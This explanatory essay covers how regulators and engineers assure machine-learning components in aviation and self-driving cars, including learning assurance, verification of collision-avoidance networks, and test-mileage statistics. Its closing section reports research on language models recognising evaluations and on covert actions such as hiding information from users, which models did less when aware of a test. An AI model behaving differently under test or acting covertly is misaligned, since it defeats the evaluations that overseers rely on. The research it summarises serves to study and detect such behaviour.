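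Staff at a shop that uses a language model to handle refunds should therefore not judge an answer by how sure it sounds. The developer could calculate a confidence score separately, check it against past refunds, and use that score to choose the wording. However, most of this evidence comes from people answering quiz questions with no consequences for mistakes, and we can learn little from it about how staff behave after reading a thousand such messages.

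### What European regulators ask for

EASA's 2024 guidance turns several of the old rules into design objectives for learned components. The system should indicate its confidence level for its output. It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the operating domain, in both range and distribution, and whether its confidence stays above a specified level. Checking the range is conventional engineering, since a program can easily test whether an altitude is below 3,000 metres. Checking the distribution requires something like a novelty detector, which has the weaknesses described above.

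Under other EASA objectives, crew training should include procedures for responding to these monitors, and users should learn of unsafe conditions in time to correct them. After a failure, the system should explain what went wrong and how it affects the results, then propose a solution. Because explanations take time to read, EASA recommends short ones when time is critical and says that in some urgent situations an explanation would be useful only afterwards. Where appropriate, users may also be able to switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them.

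How much an AI system needs to explain depends on its role. A system that only improves a traffic display needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require, but one that recommends a diversion airport needs to give the pilot grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. These objectives are sensible, but they omit the limits that are hardest to set. The guidance includes an indication of confidence but no maximum calibration error or false-alarm rate, so a developer could comply with its wording by using a monitor that pilots soon learn to ignore.

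In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Authorities can use the method of the takeover experiments to test this. If a safety case relies on a pilot noticing and correcting a wrong output within five seconds, the applicant can put pilots in a simulator, introduce such errors without warning, and count how many they correct in time.

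The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a further draft of its guidance, which covers advanced automation where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). If nobody is present, the alarm has to trigger an automatic response.

### Whether AI changes the principles

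In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the FAA says he thinks much of the discussion about people and AI presents old principles as new ones. He removes the word "AI" from four recommendations in a report on human-AI teams, including one that people must be able to predict a system's behaviour and take control in time. All four remain true when the reader fills the gap with "automation". He argues that operators need to know what a system does and how well it performs, not which algorithm it uses. He makes one exception, for explainability, because a neural network may be unable to provide the reasons for a decision.

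The experiments mostly support him. Operators' slow takeovers and ignored alarms don't depend on how the software was made, and Wiener and Curry were asking about both in 1980. The FAA's plan for AI similarly calls for using existing safety requirements and treating AI as a tool, not a human.

But his exception is too narrow. Even a network that explained every decision could be wrong with no fault to report, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer might make matters worse. Learned components should still report their failures, but the usual check against a known correct value often isn't available. Designers have to replace it with an estimate that will sometimes be wrong. This makes the alarm harder to build and changes what operators have to learn, because a warning of possible error calls for a different response from a report of a broken part.

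Regulators have in practice accepted that some new guidance is necessary. EASA says existing human-factors rules are a valid starting point but need additions for AI that assists or works with people. The FAA commissioned guidance for AI tools used in air traffic control and maintenance, including tools that generate alerts. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is written mainly for the designers of decision-support tools.

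Kaliardos and EASA differ more sharply over how to write the requirements. EASA wants some systems to support "shared situation awareness" with the user. Kaliardos objects to using such terms to describe what a machine does, and notes that the FAA does not accept "situation awareness" alone as the stated purpose of a cockpit display. His approach is more useful for alarms because it leads to requirements that are easier to test. A tester can check whether a car warns the driver at least ten seconds before it leaves its operating domain, in 99 of 100 trials, with no more than one false warning in every 50 hours of driving, but cannot easily decide whether the car and driver share an awareness of the road.

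## Checking a component that cannot be reviewed line by line

Alarms and fallbacks limit the harm a wrong output can do, but somebody still has to decide whether a component is good enough to install. With conventional software, engineers read the code and measure how much of it their tests run. Neither method works on the weights of a neural network, and regulators are still deciding what should replace these methods.

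### What review and coverage establish

Suppose an aircraft's software contains the instruction "if the angle of attack is above 15 degrees and the flaps are up, push the nose down". A reviewer who reads it knows what the software will do at 16, 20 and 40 degrees, because the same line covers all three. The reviewer can also check which requirement the line serves.

Structural coverage catches some of what reviewers miss. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that ignores the sensor during factory tests. No requirement mentions the shortcut, so tests written from the requirements never trigger it, and the coverage report lists its lines as never run.

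DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires no coverage at level D and more at each higher assurance level. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the instruction above, that takes three tests: one with a high angle and the flaps up, one with a low angle and the flaps up, and one with a high angle and the flaps down.

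Both methods rely on how people write programs. Some parts of a program run only for certain inputs, and each part has a purpose that somebody can state.

### Why one test covers a whole network

A single test can reach 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists this among the reasons existing aviation standards are not enough for learned components. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

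For a finer measure, testers could treat each neuron as a branch with two outcomes, since many networks use neurons that output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. Requiring tests to produce both outcomes for each neuron is still too easy to satisfy, because a modest variety of images will probably do so for most neurons. Testing every combination of outcomes is infeasible, as 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

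Coverage can also no longer reveal unintended behaviour in a network, or a gap in the requirements or the data, as Cofer (2023) notes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If the training images for a pedestrian detector include no wheelchair users, testing still exercises the whole network, so coverage does not expose the omission.

The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and much the same loops could run a pedestrian detector or a system that recommends altitudes. Line-by-line review still works for these loops, but a reviewer can approve every line without learning how well the detector recognises pedestrians, because that depends on weights that nobody can trace to a requirement.

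### Learning assurance

EASA replaces line-by-line review with learning assurance, a set of checks on data, training and performance that supplements the checks on code. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs it was not trained on.

Conventional development follows a V shape. Engineers work down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests of each part and of the whole. In 2020, EASA's first project on neural networks added another V for the learning, which makes a W. For a network that finds a runway in camera images, the work would go roughly as follows:

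1. Engineers define the operating domain, such as the types of runway, the weather and the distances, and set the performance the network must reach there.
2. They specify the images they need, check that these are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and keep the training, validation and test images separate.
3. They train the network and record the data, settings and tools behind each version, so that an auditor can trace the delivered network back to the run that produced it.
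4. They freeze the network and measure its performance on independent images.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the converted version behaves like the trained one.

Cofer divides the checks on the trained network into three kinds. Generalization concerns inputs between the training examples, such as a runway seen from a distance absent from the training images. Stability concerns small disturbances, such as camera noise. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain, such as the lowest visibility in which the system is allowed to operate.

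The last step matters because developers train on powerful machines and aircraft computers are small. If the team rounds the weights from 32 bits to 8 to save memory, the estimated runway position might hardly change on most images but shift by several metres on a few. The team can run both versions on the same images and compare the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to make this comparison on the integrated system, because separate checks of the hardware and software items cannot show whether the two versions agree.

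Learning assurance restores some traceability, from requirements to data and from data to a version of the network. An auditor can establish that 5,000 night images went into version 12, but not what the network learned from them. EASA therefore also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that EASA's guidance accepts that limits derived from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Developers then have to rely on tests and on a judgement about how many are enough.

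### Where the European rules stand

So far, European regulators require developers to train a network offline, before installation, and to keep it frozen in service. Under the early guidance, developers must also use supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer attached. EASA will not at first accept learned components rated A or B, the two highest assurance levels, and a developer cannot claim a lower level on the grounds that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

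EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, are not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A further proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be. It also bars safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers have to introduce new versions through a controlled change process.

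In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. This draft guidance extends beyond supervised learning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA took comments until 12 August and calls this the final concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

The industry standard that should fill in the detail, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation, are writing it together. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December, and there was no sign of publication by early December. The first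 edition will cover only frozen networks trained with supervised learning, up to level C. The committee presents it as filling a gap in the existing standards, which would stay in force for everything else.

The delay affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rules. Until the standard and the rules are final, the agency handles each application separately, using special conditions based on its draft guidance.

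### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA started with individual applications instead of general guidance. A developer proposes a use, and the agency settles whatever is new about it in an "issue paper" for that project. The agency has also told industry which characteristics of a trained network it wants developers to turn into requirements and support with evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six such characteristics. The examples in the table are invented and concern a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

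| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 500 feet of the right altitude in 99% of those cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | Error when predicting | Average error below 200 feet on new flights |
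| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the average error is below 200 feet |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | A 1% change in weight moves the answer by at most 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Examples for every band of weight, temperature and wind |

The FAA objects that the draft standard stresses the development process over evaluation of the finished network. This is a good objection because learned components lack the decades of safe flight that support aviation's trust in its process for conventional software. Following every step of the W therefore gives little evidence of how often the network will be wrong.

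But the measurements depend on the process too. If test images have leaked into the training set, the measured error is worthless, and only good records can rule that out. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which is a property of the data, not the network. The SAE and EUROCAE slides, meanwhile, describe the standard as performance-based, so the two sides seem to differ mainly in emphasis. A more serious problem for both is that engineers can check whether data are complete for weight, temperature and wind, but have no comparable way to check this for camera images.

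### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace was an early applicant with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude for a flight. An existing algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do the same job. The function is rated D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides whether to follow them. Collins and the FAA chose it so they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting flights at much risk.

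Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared them, and which tools and settings it had used. It included test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

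Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a pathfinder and conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins. Their conclusion is broader than the case supports. According to Cofer's own slides, the standard treats any software at level D as a black box. It calls for tests against the requirements, but very little evidence about the implementation and none about unintended functions. Level D does not require structural coverage, so Collins did not have to find a replacement for it. The existing algorithm can also supply the right answer for any number of test cases, an unusual advantage that a pedestrian detector, for example, does not have.

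One way to reach a higher assurance level is to add a second, dissimilar network. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues had already argued that a network for reading airport signs could meet level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they used two dissimilar networks to argue for level C. That argument depends on evidence that the two networks do not misread the same signs, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a reason to measure this instead of assuming it.

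### Runway alignment at level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a much harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, which researchers at GE Aerospace carried out, but it does not represent FAA policy. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit containing a neural network and a filter for abnormal images. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the researchers assumed level A.

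The safety case rests on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way of approving software that existing standards do not suit. Intent means that the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the product behaves as stated. Innocuity means that anything else the product does causes no unacceptable harm. Innocuity serves the same purpose as coverage does for conventional code, but its definition does not specify what evidence would establish it for a network.

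The example network shows how hard that evidence would be to get. Its developers trained it on 179,327 flight-simulator images of one runway at Grant County International Airport and tested it on 26,396 more. Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. If all three units use this network, darkness will make all three less accurate at once, so the extra cameras will give little protection. Because the test images showed the same runway as the training images, even a perfect score would not establish that the network works at another airport.

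The study aimed to develop the argument, not to qualify this network. When the researchers chose among four possible applications, they gave no weight to how mature the existing verification evidence was. The application they chose is far more dangerous than Collins's cruise-altitude function and has far less evidence behind it. Regulators have accepted evidence for a network whose errors matter little. For level A, they have a structure for an argument, but nobody has yet supported its most important premises.

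### Collision avoidance from a known table

Some networks avoid most of these problems because engineers already know every correct output. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid a collision, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. For horizontal manoeuvres there are five possible advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system looks up the situation and picks the advisory with the highest score.

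The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, but flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. The tables then fully specify what the networks should output.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used this to remove every known error. They worked on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems and proceeded in three steps:

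1. They trained networks on every point in the table. They held no data back for testing, because there are no new inputs here and memorizing the table is the aim.
2. They ran the networks on every point again and stored each one where the advice was wrong, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table called a safety net.
3. In operation, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point and checks the safety net first. It uses the network only if the point is not there.

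| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size with safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The result agrees with the table at every point, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger safety net. This is much stronger evidence than any sample of tests could give, and the researchers argue that it meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives by construction.

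The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Between those points, this system rounds to the nearest one, while the original systems interpolate. If the 41 values for each angle are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. Agreement with the table also does not show that the advice in the table is good, just as meeting its specification did not make MCAS safe.

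Christensen and colleagues compare their memory figures with the 4 GiB that a purely table-based version of ACAS X would need, but their simplified systems are far smaller than the real ones, so the comparison makes the saving look more impressive than it is. A plain list of the best advisory at every point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both are smaller than the networks with their safety nets. The method might save memory at full size, where each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points and a plain list would need more than a gigabyte. Checking that many points is feasible. At the 20 microseconds per point that the researchers measured on a desktop processor, it would take about seven hours for each part, though a larger network would be slower. It is not known how many errors a network would make on the full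 table, and so how big its safety net would have to be.

The same exhaustive check is impossible for images. The runway network takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels. If each pixel had only ten levels of brightness, there would be 10¹²⁸ possible images, and no table gives the right answer for them.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can cover inputs between the points of a table, because it proves a statement about a whole region at once. Engineers choose a region of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs B. A solver then looks for a counterexample, an input x for which the network N gives an unacceptable answer:

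x is in X and N(x) is in B

If the solver finds an input that violates the property, engineers can replay that exact input. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region it checked, including untested ones.

Reluplex was the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, and researchers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. It handles neurons that compute max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum of the inputs. Each neuron is in one of two states, outputting s when s is positive and zero otherwise. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a solver can check quickly. However, the number of combinations of states can double with each added neuron. Reluplex postpones choosing between states and avoids many of these choices, but its running time still grows exponentially with the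 size of the network.

Cofer reports that a later tool, Marabou, confirmed that a collision-avoidance network from Boeing always turned its own aircraft away when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But the tool also found that, contrary to expectation, the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Tests might have missed this because they try one situation at a time, and structural coverage can no longer help to find this kind of unintended behaviour.

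The runway network's developers wanted to analyse it with Marabou, so they cropped out the sky, turned the images grey and shrank them to 128 pixels. The network has just 32 neurons between its input and output layers. Newer tools can handle larger networks when the question is narrower, such as whether any tiny change to a particular image can alter the answer, but the proof then covers only tiny changes to that one image. Better solvers would not make it possible to prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because such a proof needs the missing specification.

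Recent work on collision avoidance has extended what engineers can check mostly by bypassing this kind of proof. A 2021 study of ACAS Xu combined a network and a safety net with formal verification. It fixed the time to closest approach and both aircraft's speeds, divided that slice of the problem into 304,000 boxes, and used solvers to check the network throughout each box. Christensen and colleagues covered all the times in their simplified tables and added the vertical system, but they checked only individual points and left extending their guarantee to the space between them for future work. They also cite a 2023 comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, which found no tool that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

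Cofer suggests that regulators could allow a network at any level up to A if it is simple enough, with a few well-defined numbers as inputs rather than images. Developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 will instead limit every network to level C. That makes sense for networks that process camera images, but it also excludes networks that engineers have compared with a complete table, which have better evidence behind them than many components the standard will admit.

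### Looking inside the network

When a network is too large for developers to prove anything useful about it, they can try to find out how it reaches its answers. EASA's guidance calls this development explainability and distinguishes it from the explanations a pilot needs in flight. Techniques include heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and methods that extract approximate rules from a network.

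Heatmaps can reveal that a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as recognising bears by the snow around them. But each heatmap covers only one image, so even a thousand sensible heatmaps do not rule out a bad one for the next image. A reviewer learns more from a line of code, because it specifies what the program does with every input that reaches it.

Cofer lists a technique that comes closer to line-by-line review. It looks for patterns of active neurons that guarantee some property of the output. Each pattern is a rule that covers many inputs, as a line of code does, and a solver can check it. The rule helps a reviewer only if someone can tell what those inputs have in common, and nothing ensures that the patterns in a neural network that processes camera images correspond to anything people can name. EASA recognises that full insight may not be possible and in that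 case expects other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

People in aviation disagree about whether anyone needs to understand how a component works internally. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for uses such as flight and air traffic control. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who described the Collins project, argued that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, since pilots do not care whether it is a neural network. Engineers already do this at level D. At higher levels, aviation has never accepted passing tests as sufficient, even for conventional software, because tests cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to test for. Taken literally, the pilots' position would also exclude a collision-avoidance network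 whose every answer engineers have checked, even though they know what it will advise without understanding its weights.

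## Working out how much test evidence is enough

Another reason aviation doesn't rely on tests is that the failure rates it requires are too low to measure. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that engineers expect none during the service life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at between 100 million and a billion flights. This corresponds to a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours.

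### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

e^(−λn)

Testers who have seen no failures cannot conclude that λ is zero, but they can rule out rates that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By convention, they rule out any rate at which it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the 95 percent upper bound:

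e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 hours can claim with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 hours. The rule also works for separate tests, so 3,000 scans read without an error support a claim of at most one error in 1,000 scans, with the same confidence.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One copy on test | 1,000 copies on test |
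|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | about 340 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years | about 340 years |

Testing is good evidence for modest reliability claims but almost useless for the strongest ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high.

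In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Developers usually fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether a trend of improvement could replace some testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after programmers removed one bug and 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and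 680,000 years.

They found one exception, a system that makes decisions rarely and that engineers can test quickly. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second. If a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. That is still some 400 million tests, and somebody has to know the right answer to each, which for medical scans would have to come from doctors.

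### What design evidence adds

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a period of safe operation should raise confidence. Strigini summarised the argument in a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. An airliner's limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to what engineers could already claim, so confidence afterwards depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

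Engineers can conclude much more from a failure-free test if they already have good reason to trust the software. With no other information, Bloomfield and Rushby write, n hours without a failure give only about a 50 percent chance of another n. On the same reasoning, the chance of another 10n is about 9 percent. The result is different if design reviews have already left engineers 95 percent confident that the software contains no relevant faults. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't matter for some time. Even with the worst failure rate between those extremes, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is about 96 percent.

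Engineers can then extend their claims in stages. Tests lasting 10,000 hours support claims about the first 100,000 hours of service, and that service supports claims about a longer period with more aircraft. The first passengers face a higher risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is still acceptable.

Developers of a pedestrian detector know that it makes mistakes, so they cannot start with 95 percent confidence that it has no faults. Testing therefore has to provide most of the evidence that a learned component is reliable enough, although it was too weak to do this for conventional components. If the system also has monitors and fallbacks, developers can at least set a reliability target for the detector that is low enough to demonstrate by testing.

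### What a clean test record assumes

The rule of three depends on how well the tests match real use, so testers have to select cases at random from the conditions the system will meet, in the right proportions. The detector that misses one pedestrian in ten on unlit roads has an overall miss rate of 0.5 percent when those roads make up 2 percent of cases. If a taxi company runs the same detector mostly in the evening and the share rises to 30 percent, the overall miss rate rises to 3.2 percent.

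The tests also have to be independent, so 3,000 successive camera frames of one street count as far fewer than 3,000 tests.

The component must also stay the same, so retraining it puts the earlier test evidence in doubt. The conditions it operates in must stay the same as well. When a city starts allowing electric scooters, for example, the component's inputs change without any change to the software.

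One failure during the test raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", but that is too strong. A tester who can run the original test can often run one half as long again. The main difficulty is that developers will want to fix the cause of the failure, and the corrected version will have no test record.

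### Driving to 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To claim with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. The distance grows with each death on the way:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to claim a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
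|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | about 435 million |
| 2 | about 580 million |
| 3 | about 710 million |

A stricter safety target needs proportionally more test miles without a death. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold reduction in road deaths would not satisfy the public. Supporting a claim of a hundredfold reduction would take 27.5 billion such miles.

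In 2016 these distances looked impractical. The test cars in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

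Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because developers aren't limited to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the same mileage would take 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and Waymo's growth since then supports him. But Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could show that cars were safe before selling rides in them. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a release, so the evidence from their miles would come too late to justify the decision to release them.

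### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles, so its rate was 82 percent lower. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000.

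Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the cities where it operates. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

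The gap between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human benchmark is too large to be due to chance, and no single correction removes it. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and Waymo's overall rate is 66 percent below even the Phoenix figure. This is strong evidence that the cars Waymo has run so far injured fewer people on city streets than ordinary drivers would have.

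*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports similar results from an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, read the crash reports, and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher.

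The study depended on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report, and on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so nobody could calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, limits its results to the driverless cars it studied and calls sorting reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

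### Deaths

Waymo's figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, because the company counts deaths together with serious injuries. It had about three crashes in that combined category where human drivers would have had 58, but this comparison does not provide a separate death rate.

At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's benchmark covers only cars on city streets.

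A fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes probably also has fewer fatal ones if both happen in the same kinds of situation. This inference is weaker for rare situations that produce few minor injuries before a fatal one, such as driving into a closed freeway lane where people are working.

### Pooling software versions

Waymo has changed its software many times over the 271.3 million miles, so they are not a test of one system. In the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that every update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the experience gained before it.

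Suppose ten versions each drove a tenth of the distance, and nine had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles while the newest had 2.2. The pooled rate would be 0.67, the rate Waymo reports, although the version now on the road would have more than four times the injury crash rate of the others.

Judging each version only on its own miles greatly weakens claims about deaths. The newest version would have about 27 million miles, so even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Injury crashes are common enough to judge each version separately. At the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, 27 million miles would bring about 100 injury crashes, so testers could easily tell a version that had 14 from one that had 60. Waymo could answer much of this criticism by publishing its injury crashes for each major version.

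One reply to Koopman is that most updates are meant to fix faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect. Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a developer's claim that fails on the most favourable assumptions will also fail on realistic ones. Strigini's argument supports using the rule of three to reject claims, but not using pooled miles to approve the next version.

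Waymo says that its crash comparison describes past performance, and that it decides whether a new release is safe enough through a separate review and safety case. That division is sensible, but it means that Waymo did not rely on the 82 percent figure to put any particular version into service.

Koopman also thinks developers are tempted to choose a favourable human baseline, and that an average can hide risk that is concentrated or shifted onto other people. Waymo's baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than an attentive, sober driver would be. The company defends this baseline as the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and says mileage data for sober drivers alone are hard to obtain.

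When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Growth has since shortened that time considerably, but his condition that no update ever introduces a new defect still applies.

### Software that recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, software in the company's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times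 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it, since the cars would have passed every one. Investigators could also look for the switch in the code, because people had written it as explicit instructions.

Language models can pick up a similar ability without anyone programming it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in a collection of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model scored 83 percent and people scored 92 percent, so many of the tests were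 plainly artificial.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined whether models do. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they were aware than when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. More recent models pose the same difficulty. In replays by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

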